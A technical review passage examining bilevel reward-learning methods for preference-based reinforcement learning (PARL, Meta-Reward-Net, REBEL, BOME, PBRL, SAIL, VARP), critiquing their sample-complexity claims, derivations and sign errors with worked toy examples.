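*PARL* calls this a sample-complexity bound, but the analysis assumes exact values for all the gradients and second derivatives, so it does not count samples. The proof also sets K = t + 1 in round t, so the inner runs get longer each round, and a thousand reward updates would take about 500,000 policy updates, each with an exact gradient. The constant in the bound contains the fourth power of the trajectory length used at the outer level, which is 6.25 million for a 50-step clip. The theorem describes how the error shrinks, but it can't be used to estimate how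 long a walker has to train.

### PARL's control experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues compare A-PARL with PEBBLE, with PEBBLE plus SURF and with an agent trained on the hidden reward. They use scripted teachers and plot true return, averaged over five runs, for the walker, door opening and button pressing. A-PARL learns faster than PEBBLE with or without SURF and comes close to the hidden-reward agent. They report that it needs up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task. In a visual check after 500,000 steps, the A-PARL agent opened the door and the PEBBLE agent got stuck.

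All the methods used the same learning rates, optimiser and other settings, so this is a reasonable test of whether the additions help, but a weaker test of the hypergradient. The experiments used first-order approximations, according to the appendix, and trained the policies with SAC instead of the plain policy gradient in the theorem. The good results could therefore come from a term that only loosely resembles the derived one. The comparison with SURF also favours A-PARL, because Chakraborty and colleagues limited SURF's data augmentation and acknowledge that more could have improved SURF significantly.

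### Differentiating through one critic update

*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) brought bilevel optimisation to preference-based reinforcement learning a year before PARL, in a form that needs much less computation. Its inner problem trains SAC's critic Q instead of the policy, and the method differentiates through a single update of Q.

Let w be the critic's weights. The algorithm copies the critic and moves the copy one gradient step towards the targets set by the current reward model. The copy's new weights ŵ now depend on ν. The algorithm then tests the copy on the labelled clips, predicting that the teacher prefers σ¹ to σ⁰ with probability

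exp Q(s¹₀, a¹₀) / [exp Q(s¹₀, a¹₀) + exp Q(s⁰₀, a⁰₀)],

where s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action of each clip. The cross-entropy of these predictions is the outer loss. For one transition from the replay buffer, and with η the critic's learning rate, its gradient with respect to the reward weights is

2η [ ∇L(ŵ) · ∇_w Q(s, a) ] ∇_ν r(s, a; ν).

The bracket is a single number, which is negative when raising the critic's estimate at (s, a) would improve the critic's predictions of the teacher's labels. In that case, gradient descent raises the learned reward at (s, a). The formula contains no Hessian because the reward is an additive term in the critic's target. After the reward update, the algorithm discards the copy and trains the real critic on the new reward. It also keeps the ordinary preference loss. For the walker, it makes a bilevel update every 1,000 steps.

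This method's outer loss uses a fixed dataset of labelled clips, so the calculation includes the reward's effect on the critic but not its effect on which clips the agent produces. PEBBLE's loss is missing the same dependence. In the dive example, this method would still leave out p′.

The critic's output is also a rough stand-in for a clip's value. It estimates the current policy's return from the clip's first step onwards, while the teacher saw 50 steps of an older policy's behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, about 60% of the estimate comes from after the clip has ended.

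Liu and colleagues ran each method ten times on three DeepMind tasks and six Meta-World tasks with an error-free scripted teacher. Label budgets ranged from 100 for the walker, the cheetah, button pressing and window opening to 10,000 for hammering. *Meta-Reward-Net* beat PEBBLE, SURF and a PPO version of the 2017 method, though agents trained on the hidden reward still did best. In further tests on the walker and door opening with 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, its advantage shrank as labels were added. The method therefore helps most when labels are scarce, and its advantage with 100 labels is weak evidence of how much it would help with the 1,000 labels common in other work.

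They attribute the gain to a more accurate critic and measured the critic's mean squared error against true values on ten trajectories.

| Method | Walker | Door opening |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| PEBBLE with SURF | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.32 |
| *Meta-Reward-Net* | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| SAC on the hidden reward | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

The ranges are standard deviations over ten runs. *Meta-Reward-Net* improves on PEBBLE by about 1.4 standard errors for the walker and 1.6 for the door, so the accuracy explanation is plausible but weakly supported.

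The paper also proves that the squared gradient of the outer loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T updates. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the proof sets the critic's learning rate to a constant divided by T, and the outer gradient is proportional to that rate. If the critic's gradients are bounded, the outer gradient shrinks towards zero as T grows even when the reward model learns nothing.

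### How many samples the theory asks for

Later analyses include the number of samples needed, which PARL's does not. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hypergradient with a penalty for falling short of the best policy, so it needs only first derivatives. The abstract and comparison table give a sample complexity of ε^(−7/2), where ε is the permitted error, but the list of contributions gives ε^(−3/2). The analysis assumes weak gradient domination, which roughly means that the reward loss is steep wherever it is far from its minimum.

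Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, report a sample complexity of ε⁻², compared with ε⁻³ for a 2025 penalty method by Gaur and others. The difference comes from a trade-off between two errors in the penalty method's gradient. With penalty parameter σ and B samples per update, the approximation error is of order σ² and the sampling error is of order 1/(σ²B). Keeping both errors below ε requires σ² = ε and B = 1/ε², and there are about 1/ε updates, so the method needs ε⁻³ samples in total. Without the approximation error from σ, 1/ε samples per update are enough, which reduces the total to ε⁻².

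They avoid both the penalty and the Hessian by using the form of the best policy when the inner problem has an entropy bonus. That policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/α), a Boltzmann distribution, so the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the reward weights is

∇_ν log π(a | s) = [ W(s, a) − U(s) ] / α.

Here W is the expected discounted sum of future reward gradients after taking action a, and U is the average of W over actions. An algorithm can learn both as it would learn a critic, with ∇_ν r in place of the reward. In the dive example, W is 1 for a dive and U is 0.67, which gives p′ = 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22 without inverting a matrix. But the reward gradient has one component for every reward weight, so the extra critic would need about 140,000 outputs for a single network of PEBBLE's size on the walker.

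| Analysis | Samples, up to logarithms | Increase when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01 | Main structural assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, *PARL* | Not counted | – | Unique best policy, Hessian never close to singular |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2024 | ε^(−7/2) | about 3,200 times | Weak gradient domination of the reward loss |
| Gaur and others, 2025 | ε⁻³ | 1,000 times | Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on the outer objective |
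| Saxena and colleagues, 2026 | ε⁻² | 100 times | Policy network close to the Boltzmann policy |

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the squared slope to be at least proportional to the gap from the best value, so any point where the slope is zero must be optimal. The exponents show how quickly the amount of data needed grows as the permitted error falls. They do not give the number of clips a robot needs, which also depends on the constants, and they do not distinguish simulated steps from human labels, which are harder to obtain.

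### Assumptions that robot policies break

PARL assumes that the inner problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which often fails in robotics. For example, a walking robot may settle into a shuffle that every small change makes worse. The gradient of its expected reward is then zero, even though striding would earn far more.

The requirements of a unique best policy and an invertible Hessian fail even more generally. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by any positive number and dividing those out of it by the same number leaves every action unchanged. A continuous family of weight settings therefore gives the same best policy, and the Hessian is singular along it. PARL says tabular softmax policies meet the requirements, but adding the same number to every action's score in a state leaves those policies unchanged too. Without an entropy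 bonus, there may be no best weights at all. In the dive example, the slope becomes p(1 − p)(x − c), which is positive for every θ at x = 3, so the log-odds grow without limit.

The proof also needs a bound on the gradient of log π. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient with respect to the mean is (a − mean)/σ², where σ is now the standard deviation. An action one standard deviation from the mean gives a gradient of 10 when σ is 0.1 and 100 when σ is 0.01. The gradient grows without limit as actions get further from the mean, so no fixed bound covers them all. The bound on rewards does hold, because PEBBLE's reward model already has a bounded output.

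Saxena and colleagues drop the uniqueness requirement and allow the policy network to differ from the Boltzmann policy, but this mismatch causes an error in the hypergradient that more samples cannot remove. The error matters for SAC because its usual policy is a Gaussian passed through a tanh. If the walker could recover from a stumble with either leg, exp(Q/α) might have two separate peaks, and a single Gaussian would have to fit one peak or spread across both.

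Such conditions can usually be checked in full only for very small problems. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the state is a single number between −1 and 1, there are two possible actions, and trajectories last two steps. The walker's problem is far larger in all three respects.

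## How the problem is reduced to first derivatives

The expensive part of the hypergradient is the response of the best policy to a change in the reward. In the January 2025 version of *REBEL*, Chakraborty and colleagues avoid calculating it. They replace the inner problem with a constraint, the constraint with a penalty, and the penalty with a simpler bound. This leaves the usual preference loss plus the agent-preference term, which needs only first derivatives and costs little to add to PEBBLE. (An unrelated algorithm for training language models is also called REBEL.)

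Each step can be checked by hand. The steps up to the penalty are standard and also appear in better-founded methods. The last step discards the part of the penalty that contains the information about the policy's response.

### The inner problem as a penalty

Let F(ν, π) be the average log-probability that the reward model gives to the teacher's labels when the clips come from policy π, and let V(ν, π) be the expected learned return of π. Let π*(ν) be the policy with the highest learned return. The two-level problem is to choose the ν that maximises F(ν, π*(ν)).

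The derivation first treats π as a second free variable and constrains its learned return:

maximise F(ν, π) over ν and π, subject to V(ν, π) ≥ V(ν, π*(ν)).

No policy can earn more than the best one, so only the best policies satisfy the constraint. This value-function reformulation therefore has the same solutions as the original problem. If several policies tie for best, the solution is the one with the highest F.

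Gradient methods can't easily follow such a constraint, so the next step turns it into a penalty:

maximise F(ν, π) + λ [ V(ν, π) − V(ν, π*(ν)) ].

The bracket is zero if π is a best policy and negative otherwise, so λ sets the price of falling short. (The earlier version of *REBEL* has the two returns in the opposite order.)

At any finite λ, the solution can trade a little return for a higher F, although the earlier version also describes this step as exact. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) prove in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* that if F always lies between −C/2 and C/2, then λ ≥ C/δ keeps the shortfall in return below δ. For the walker, rewards between −1 and 1 limit the loss on a pair of 50-step clips to about 100, so C is 200. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is about 100, so a λ of 200 keeps the shortfall to 1% of that. A smaller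 λ may also be enough.

### Recovering the response from two policies

The dive example shows how a penalty can replace second derivatives. With x = 3 and SAC's α = 1, the best policy dives 66.5% of the time. The penalised policy dives slightly less, because the reward model predicts dive–stride pairs badly and avoiding them raises F. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero shows that this policy's log-odds of diving are exactly 1/λ lower than the best policy's. The numerator is the difference between the loss on a dive pair (1.31) and the loss on the other pairs (0.31).

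Let p* be the best policy's share of dives and p the penalised policy's share. The slope of the penalised loss with respect to x is then

0.73 p + λ (p* − p).

The first part is the direct effect, as in ordinary reward learning. The second part stands in for the indirect effect.

| λ | Share of dives, penalised policy | λ (p* − p) | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.243 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 64.3% | 0.226 | 0.696 |
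| 100 | 66.3% | 0.223 | 0.708 |
| Exact hypergradient | 66.5% | 0.223 | 0.709 |

The calculation trains one policy on the learned reward alone and another on the learned reward plus a slight incentive from F, then multiplies the difference between them by λ. This avoids differentiating either policy with respect to the reward. Both policies are needed because with only one, the difference would be zero, and so would the estimate of the response. At λ = 10, the total is already within 2% of the exact value.

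### The envelope step

The penalty contains V(ν, π*(ν)), where the reward weights again appear twice, once in the reward and once through the best policy. The chain rule produces a term for each. The term through the policy is the derivative of V with respect to π, multiplied by the response of π*. At the best policy the derivative of V is zero, so the whole term vanishes, however large the response is. This is the envelope theorem, and it leaves

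∇V(ν, π*(ν)) = E[ Σ γʰ ∇r(s_h, a_h; ν) ], with states and actions from π*.

An algorithm can estimate this by running the policy and averaging the gradient of the reward network over the steps.

In the dive example, raising x from 3 to 3.1 increases the learned return by 0.0665 if the policy stays fixed and by 0.0676 if it adapts. The difference of 0.0011 shrinks with the square of the change in x, so it doesn't affect the slope.

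This step is correct under two conditions. First, π* has to be the best policy for the current reward. For a policy halfway through training, the derivative of V with respect to π is not zero, so the formula omits a term. Second, the slope has to be defined, and ties between best policies can prevent this. If an agent with no entropy bonus chose between a stride worth 2 and a dive worth x, the best return would be the larger of 2 and x, and its slope would jump from 0 to 1 at x = 2. Shen and colleagues therefore require all best policies to give the same gradient, and show that a regularised inner problem meets this condition because its best policy is unique. The inner problem in *REBEL* has no such regulariser as written, though an entropy bonus like SAC's would supply one.

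### Dropping the current policy's return

The last step removes V(ν, π). Adding a constant to every reward leaves the preference loss unchanged, so the derivation takes all rewards to be non-negative. V(ν, π) is then non-negative as well, and

F(ν, π) + λ [ V(ν, π) − V(ν, π*(ν)) ] ≥ F(ν, π) − λ V(ν, π*(ν)).

Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the right-hand side, which is the likelihood of the labels minus λ times the learned return of the best policy.

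The inequality holds, but maximising a lower bound reliably raises the objective only if the bound is close to the objective. Here they differ by λV(ν, π), which the step drops. This gap is largest at the solution, where π is the best policy.

Setting π = π* shows the effect on the reward model. The gradient of the full penalty in ν is

λ [ ∇V(ν, π*) − ∇V(ν, π*) ] = 0,

while the lower bound still contributes

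−λ ∇V(ν, π*).

At the solution, therefore, the full penalty does not regularise the reward. All of the regularisation in the practical algorithm comes from the slack in the bound.

The agent-preference term pushes on a behaviour's reward by an amount that depends only on how often the agent does it. The indirect part of the hypergradient also depends on how well the reward model predicts the labels, and it can push the other way. In the dive example at x = 0, the model predicts dive–stride pairs better than stride–shuffle pairs, so the loss falls if the agent dives more. The indirect part then raises the dive's learned sum with a force of 0.015, whereas the agent-preference term lowers it with a force of 0.09λ.

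The non-negativity assumption does not affect the update. PEBBLE's reward network outputs values between −1 and 1, so adding 1 to each would satisfy the assumption. This would not change any gradient, but it would add about 100λ to the slack when γ is 0.99.

λ also has a different effect in the lower bound. A larger λ in the penalty brings the solution closer to that of the two-level problem, but in the lower bound it gives the labels less influence. With λ = 200, the added term could reach about 20,000, while a pair that the model cannot tell apart contributes a loss of only 0.69. A usable λ therefore has to be small. Chakraborty and colleagues found that reducing λ helped up to a point, which is expected of the weight on a regulariser but not of a penalty constant.

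The term may still improve the reward, since a regulariser can be useful without approximating the hypergradient. But the derivation gives no reason to expect this, so evidence that the term helps has to come from experiments.

### The algorithm and its cost

The listing in the earlier version of *REBEL* follows PEBBLE's loop closely:

1. Initialise the critic and the policy, and start with an empty set of labelled pairs.
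2. Every K iterations, collect M pairs of trajectories, get a label for each pair from the teacher, and add the pairs to the set.
3. Draw minibatches of labelled pairs and take gradient steps on the reward weights.
4. Act with the current policy, and store each transition together with the reward that the model gives it.
5. Draw minibatches of stored transitions and update the critic and the policy.

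Step 3 of the listing should use the agent-preference term, but it mistakenly cites the equation for the policy's return. The listing also has no line for relabelling old transitions after the reward changes, although PEBBLE depends on this relabelling.

The January 2025 version cites its equation 9, the lower-bound objective, for both the reward update and the policy update. The equation suits the reward update but does not give the policy an ordinary reward-maximising gradient. The free policy π appears only in F, so following the gradient would train the agent to produce clips whose labels the reward model predicts well. In the dive example, the agent would dive less because dive pairs are hard to predict, but nothing would favour striding over shuffling. If one network stood for both π and π*, the term −λV would train it to get less reward. The derivation has dropped λV(ν, π), the term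 that trained the policy to increase reward. A working implementation must therefore get its policy update elsewhere, presumably from the usual actor–critic step on the learned reward.

The regularisation term adds little computation. A pair of 50-step clips takes 100 evaluations of the reward network, so one pass over a session's 100 pairs takes 10,000. Averaging the learned reward over one 1,000-step episode adds 1,000 more, or 10%. The replay buffer already contains recent episodes, so the term can be computed without extra simulation.

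Part of the saving in computation comes from using the current policy in place of π*(ν). That policy was trained on the previous reward, and it gets further out of date as step 3 changes ν. Retraining it after every reward update would follow the derivation more closely but take far more computation.

### Keeping both terms: *BOME* and penalty-based reinforcement learning

Chakraborty and colleagues cite *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022) for the claim that the reformulation needs only first derivatives. The BOME method starts from the same constraint and uses the same envelope step, but keeps both returns.

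In reinforcement-learning terms, each round of BOME starts from the current policy π and improves a copy on the current reward, by default for ten gradient steps. The improved copy stands in for π*. BOME treats the copy as a constant, calculates the gap q between the two returns, and updates ν and π together to reduce the outer loss and the gap. It sets λ afresh each time:

λ = max( η − ∇f · ∇q / ‖∇q‖², 0 ),

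where f is the outer loss and η is 0.5 by default. If reducing f also closes the gap quickly enough, λ is zero. If the two aims conflict, λ is just large enough for the step to keep closing the gap.

Ye and colleagues also point out the problem that undermines the last step in *REBEL*. When the inner problem is solved, both q and its gradient are zero, so the usual optimality condition, ∇f + λ∇q = 0, fails at any finite λ unless ∇f is also zero. They therefore define a solution as the limit of points where q is still slightly above zero, with λ allowed to grow as q approaches zero. Similarly, in the dive example, λ multiplied a difference between policies that shrank towards zero, and the product settled at 0.223.

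The convergence theorem uses a single measure of error that combines the remaining conflict between the two aims with the size of the gap. This error has a main term that falls in proportion to K^(−1/4) over K rounds and a second term that shrinks exponentially with the number of inner steps. Halving the main term takes 16 times as many rounds. A second theorem covers inner problems with several local optima, where a walker might settle into a shuffle, for example, but it only guarantees convergence relative to the local optimum that gradient descent reaches.

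Their experiments cover toy problems, cleaning mislabelled training data, tuning regularisation and learning a sequence of image-recognition tasks, but not training a reinforcement-learning policy. On one image-recognition sequence, BOME reached a mean accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 78.4% for a method that differentiates through the inner steps. On another, the two did about equally well. A single inner step was often enough, which is encouraging for robotics, where each inner step uses a lot of resources.

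Shen and colleagues adapt the penalty to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, PBRL, trains a nearly optimal policy on the current reward in each round and then updates ν and a second policy together. For preference learning, the contribution of the penalty to the reward gradient is

λ { E_π[ Σ γᵗ ∇r ] − E_π*[ Σ γᵗ ∇r ] }.

The penalty raises the learned reward for behaviour that is more common under π than under π* and lowers it for behaviour that is less common. Adding the same constant to every reward changes both averages equally, so the penalty does not push the overall reward level up or down. *REBEL* keeps only the second average, so the constant no longer cancels.

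The paper gives a second penalty, based on the Bellman equation. It scores only the first action in each state, on the assumption that the best policy is followed afterwards. For this penalty, δ limits the first-action gap rather than the shortfall in return, and the required λ grows as δ^(−1/2) instead of δ^(−1). Reducing δ a hundredfold therefore requires a λ ten times as large, compared with a hundred times for the return penalty.

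With either penalty, reaching an error of ε takes a number of iterations proportional to λ/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Enforcing the inner problem more strictly, with a larger λ, therefore makes training longer. The theory also assumes finite sets of states and actions, which excludes the walker.

Shen and colleagues compared PBRL with the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues on three Atari games, using scripted labels for both. On Seaquest, the two methods reached similar final scores, but the older one was less stable. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, PBRL scored higher than the older method and about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. These results show that a two-policy method can work with neural networks, but they do not isolate the effect of the missing dependence, because PBRL also changes how the agent trains.

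### Sampling noise and single-loop successors

*On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a penalty analysis for reinforcement learning, where gradient estimates are biased. Sampling noise is another obstacle for penalty methods, because they multiply a small difference between two policies by a large λ. In the dive example, suppose an algorithm estimated each policy's share of dives from that policy's own clips. To get a standard error of 10% in the response, it would need about 90,000 clips per policy at λ = 10 and nine million at λ = 100.

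*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* removes most of this noise by evaluating both policies on the same trajectories. The algorithm weights each trajectory by how much more or less likely the second policy is to produce it than the first, so the noise in the difference shrinks along with the difference. In the dive example, about 50 clips are enough, whether λ is 100 or 1,000. The algorithm's small parameter c plays the role of 1/λ. The algorithm keeps both policies and their critics throughout training and updates them alongside the reward.

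The paper's guarantee allows continuous states but only a finite set of actions, so it covers the walker's 24 observations but not its continuous joint commands. It also relies on a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. The paper uses an example to show that some such structure is necessary, because even a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability can get stuck where the slope is zero but the return is not the best available.

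In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) update the reward, the policies and the value estimates in one loop at different speeds, so the guarantee keeps improving as training continues. Earlier methods retrain the policy almost to completion before each reward update. The user has to fix the target accuracy in advance to know how long to train the policy, and running these methods for longer doesn't reduce the error further.

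They also gradually reduce the weight of the entropy bonus to zero. The final policy then maximises the learned return itself, and if several policies tie, it is the most random of them. With a fixed entropy weight, the sample complexity is ε⁻³. Solving the original problem without an entropy bonus raises it to ε⁻¹⁰, so reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as many samples. The theory covers finite sets of states and actions, and the experiments cover a grid world and training a small language model to write happy tweets.

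### Reading the reward off the policy: *SAIL*

All these methods search for a policy to match each reward. In language-model training, a formula can give that policy directly. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to combine the two levels into one. The paper shares authors with *PARL*, but it warns that hypergradient approximations like those used in robotics can be arbitrarily bad.

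Their inner problem trains a language model π to earn a high reward r(x, y) for its response y to a prompt x, with β times the KL divergence from a reference model π₀ as a penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Saxena and colleagues use a formula of this kind to calculate how the best policy responds to the reward. Ding and colleagues solve it for the reward instead:

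r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

The rescaling factor Z is hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a teacher compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the formula into the preference loss leaves the policy as the only unknown. The inner problem needs no constraint, because every policy the algorithm considers is already the best for the reward it implies.

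This substitution also underlies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. SAIL draws responses from the current policy, so its gradient has a second part:

∇J = E[ ∇f ] + E[ f ( ∇log π(y¹ | x) + ∇log π(y² | x) ) ],

where f is the log-probability of the label on responses y¹ and y². The first part is the DPO gradient. The second accounts for the policy's effect on which responses appear in the comparisons, and it corresponds to the indirect part of the hypergradient. It contains no Hessian, because the policy's own weights are now the variables.

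The formula requires a reference policy because the implied reward is a ratio of probabilities. A uniform reference would satisfy the algebra, and the KL penalty would then be equivalent to an entropy bonus. In the dive example, the agent strides 24.5% of the time and shuffles 9%, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1, which is the difference between the learned sums for striding and shuffling. But a uniform reference, unlike a pre-trained language model, gives no information about which behaviour is competent.

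A random walker is a poor reference. A policy that walks may have a KL divergence of about 3,000 from it over an episode, while the learned return can rise by at most 2,000 because PEBBLE's reward model is bounded. Learning to walk can then increase the regularised objective only if β is below 0.67, but with a β small enough to allow this, the reference would do little to prevent reward hacking.

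The cancellation of Z also depends on comparing complete responses to the same prompt. Let v(s) be the best future return from state s, including the KL penalty. In a deterministic simulator, and ignoring the discount, the summed reward of a clip is

β Σ log[ π*(a | s)/π₀(a | s) ] + v(first state) − v(state after the last step).

The v terms cancel for two complete responses to the same prompt, because both start in the same state and nothing follows their last step. Two clips of the walker usually begin in different postures and stop mid-stride, so an algorithm would have to learn v as well, and the two-level problem would no longer reduce to a loss on the policy alone.

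Ding and colleagues test three variants, named after the sources of their prompts, responses and labels. In DDP, the responses come from the dataset, but the policy supplies some of the labels. In DPP, the policy generates some responses and labels them too. In DPR, the policy generates responses and a separate reward model labels them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the better answer in the dataset. The extra time was measured on a model with half a billion parameters.

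| Training method | Win rate, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | Win rate, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | Extra time over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.2% | 39.1% | – |
| SAIL, DDP | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12% |
| SAIL, DPP | 46.7% | 50.4% | 86% |
| SAIL, DPR | 42.3% | 47.2% | 189% |

DPP and DPR beat DPO on both models, whereas DDP did worse than DPO on Llama-3. Only DPP and DPR include the gradient for the policy's effect on its responses, but they are also the only variants that train on fresh responses. The main baseline is DPO on fixed data, because Ding and colleagues considered iterative DPO too resource-intensive for a main comparison. As in the robot experiments, the results therefore do not show how much of the improvement comes from the extra gradient and how much from newer data.

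The algorithm also multiplies the added gradient by a coefficient of 0.2 or 0.3 and draws at most 30% of the data for DPP and DPR from the policy. In tests of DPP on the small model, a coefficient above 0.4 or a policy share above 30% could make training unstable. Even with an exact formula for the best policy, Ding and colleagues had to limit how strongly the model learned from its own behaviour.

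## Whether the term raises or lowers reward on the agent's behaviour

The derivation in the January 2025 version of *REBEL* ends with a term that lowers the learned return of the agent's own behaviour, whereas the term in the first version, from December 2023, raises it. Both versions call the term agent preference and report that it improves on PEBBLE. In the formulas below, F is again the average log-probability of the teacher's labels, and V is the current policy's learned return.

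### The signs in print

Two months after the January version, an overlapping group of researchers published *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), a second method that uses a vision-language model as the teacher. It adds the same agent-preference term to the reward model's loss, but with the opposite sign to the January derivation.

| Version | Printed objective for the reward weights | Effect on the agent's learned return |
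|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, December 2023, equation 5 | Maximise F + λV | Raises it |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, April 2024 | Maximise F + λV | Raises it |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, January 2025, equation 9 | Maximise F − λV, with V taken at the best policy | Lowers it |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, January 2025, equation 10 | Minimise F + λV | Lowers it, and fits the labels backwards |
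| Singh and colleagues, March 2025, equations 3 to 5 | Minimise the label loss + λE[−R], where R is the learned return | Raises it |

Equation 10 contains a misprint, because minimising F would train the reward model to get the labels wrong. Putting a minus sign in front of F would correct it and give the same objective as equation 9, in which the term lowers the return. Changing "minimise" to "maximise" would also correct it, but would give the 2023 objective, in which the term raises the return. The derivation supports adding the minus sign, but the accompanying text supports maximising, because Chakraborty and colleagues still describe the term as favouring a reward with a higher value at the current policy. Their algorithm listing doesn't settle which correction is right, because it minimises equation 9, which the derivation maximises.

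The April 2024 version has a further problem. Its penalty is λ times the amount by which the best policy's return exceeds that of the policy being trained. This amount is never negative, so maximising it rewards the policy for falling short of the best one.

The formula in *VARP* is clear, but the explanation contradicts it. Singh and colleagues write that the term grows when the agent's return is small, "preventing [the reward model] from assigning large rewards to unsuccessful behaviors". The term does grow when the return is small. If the robot arm misses the drawer and the reward model gives the episode a total of −50, the term adds 50λ to the loss. But gradient descent can reduce the term only by giving the missed attempt a higher reward, which the term is supposed to prevent. The explanation would make more sense if R were the true return, but the true return does not depend on the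 reward model's weights, so the term would then have no gradient.

There seems to be no released code for either method, so it is unknown which sign produced the published results. A plot of the average learned reward during training could show which one was used. If λ is large enough to matter, the average should move towards the network's upper limit of 1 under the sign that raises reward, and towards −1 under the sign that lowers it.

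### One label against the term

A small example shows what each sign does to a label. There are two behaviours, A and B, each lasting one step, and the agent always does A. Their learned rewards, a and b, lie between −1 and 1. The teacher has compared the two once and preferred B. With the raising sign, the reward model minimises

log(1 + e^(a−b)) − λa.

Raising b always reduces this loss, so b goes to its limit of 1. The slope with respect to a is the model's probability that the teacher prefers A, minus λ. Training therefore moves a until that probability equals λ, unless a reaches a limit first.

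At λ = 0.1, the best value of a would be below the lower limit of −1, so a stays at −1. The gap between the rewards is then 2, and the model predicts that B wins with probability 0.88, the same as without the term. At λ = 0.3, a rises to 0.15 and the probability falls to 0.70. At λ = 0.5, a reaches 1, the same as b, and the probability is 0.50. The reward model then no longer reflects the teacher's preference, and an agent trained on it gets no more reward by switching to B.

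With the lowering sign, the term becomes +λa. The label and the term both push a down, so a stays at −1 for every λ. If the teacher prefers A instead, the results for the two signs swap. The table gives the fitted probability of the teacher's actual choice.

| λ | Raising sign, B preferred | Raising sign, A preferred | Lowering sign, B preferred | Lowering sign, A preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
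| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Whether the term raises or lowers reward on the agent's behaviour, it makes no difference when it agrees with the preference label and weakens the label when it disagrees. Raising the reward therefore does harm when the agent is doing the worse of the two behaviours, and lowering it does harm when the agent is doing the better one.

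One good argument for a term that raises reward on the agent's behaviour is that, while training goes well, the agent's newest clips are usually better than its old ones, so the term agrees with most of the labels that involve them. But during reward hacking the newest clips are worse. Raising their reward then helps to preserve the fault in the learned reward, while lowering it helps to remove the fault.

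The values of λ in the table apply only to this example. *REBEL* discounts rewards in both the clip and the episode. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward per step adds up to about 39.5 times its value over a 50-step clip and about 100 times over a 1,000-step episode. If every labelled pair compares A with B, the label then disappears at λ = 0.20 instead of 0.5. Singh and colleagues do not discount, and they sum the label loss over the dataset instead of averaging it, so with 1,000 labels the label disappears at λ = 25. A value of λ from one paper therefore can't be used in the other, even where the signs agree.

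With the averaged loss, the term can also cancel the labels more easily than these figures suggest. If only a tenth of the labelled pairs involve A, the labels' effect on a is a tenth as strong, and a λ of 0.02 is enough to cancel it. This applies to new behaviour, because few of the stored comparisons contain it.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the preference loss on clips of equal length unchanged, but over a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99 it changes the agent-preference term by about 100λc. The reward model can therefore improve its objective indefinitely by increasing c if the term raises reward on the agent's behaviour, or by decreasing c if the term lowers it. Neither objective has a solution unless the reward is limited in some way.

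The tanh output of PEBBLE's network limits each step's reward to between −1 and 1. But the term still pushes on the overall reward level, and near the limit this reduces the contrast between behaviours. Suppose the tanh inputs are 0 for each step of one clip and 1 for each step of another. The outputs are 0 and 0.76, so over 50 steps the summed rewards differ by 38, and the predicted probability that the second clip is preferred is almost 1. Adding 3 to both inputs gives outputs of 0.9951 and 0.9993. The sums then differ by only 0.21, and the predicted probability falls to 0.55. The label loss counteracts this shift, so the outcome depends on λ. The gradient through the tanh is also much smaller near the limit, at about 1% of its maximum for an input of 3, which makes later corrections slow.

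Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward after each fit, which removes its overall level before the agent trains. Rescaling cannot restore differences in reward that the network has already lost.

With a reference behaviour, the term becomes λ times the difference between the agent's learned return and that of a fixed set of clips of the same length, so the constant c cancels. In the one-step example, if the reference is an equal mix of A and B, the term is λ(a − b)/2. With the raising sign and B preferred, the fitted probability settles at 1 − λ/2, which is 0.75 at λ = 0.5, and the output needs no limit. With the lowering sign, the output still needs a limit, because the label and the term both widen the gap between the rewards, and it grows without end, as it can under the ordinary loss.

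### Does a high return keep the new reward close to the old one?

In the 2023 version, Chakraborty and colleagues justify using the term to raise reward on the agent's behaviour by arguing that a reward function that gives the current policy a high return is "not very different from the previous reward".

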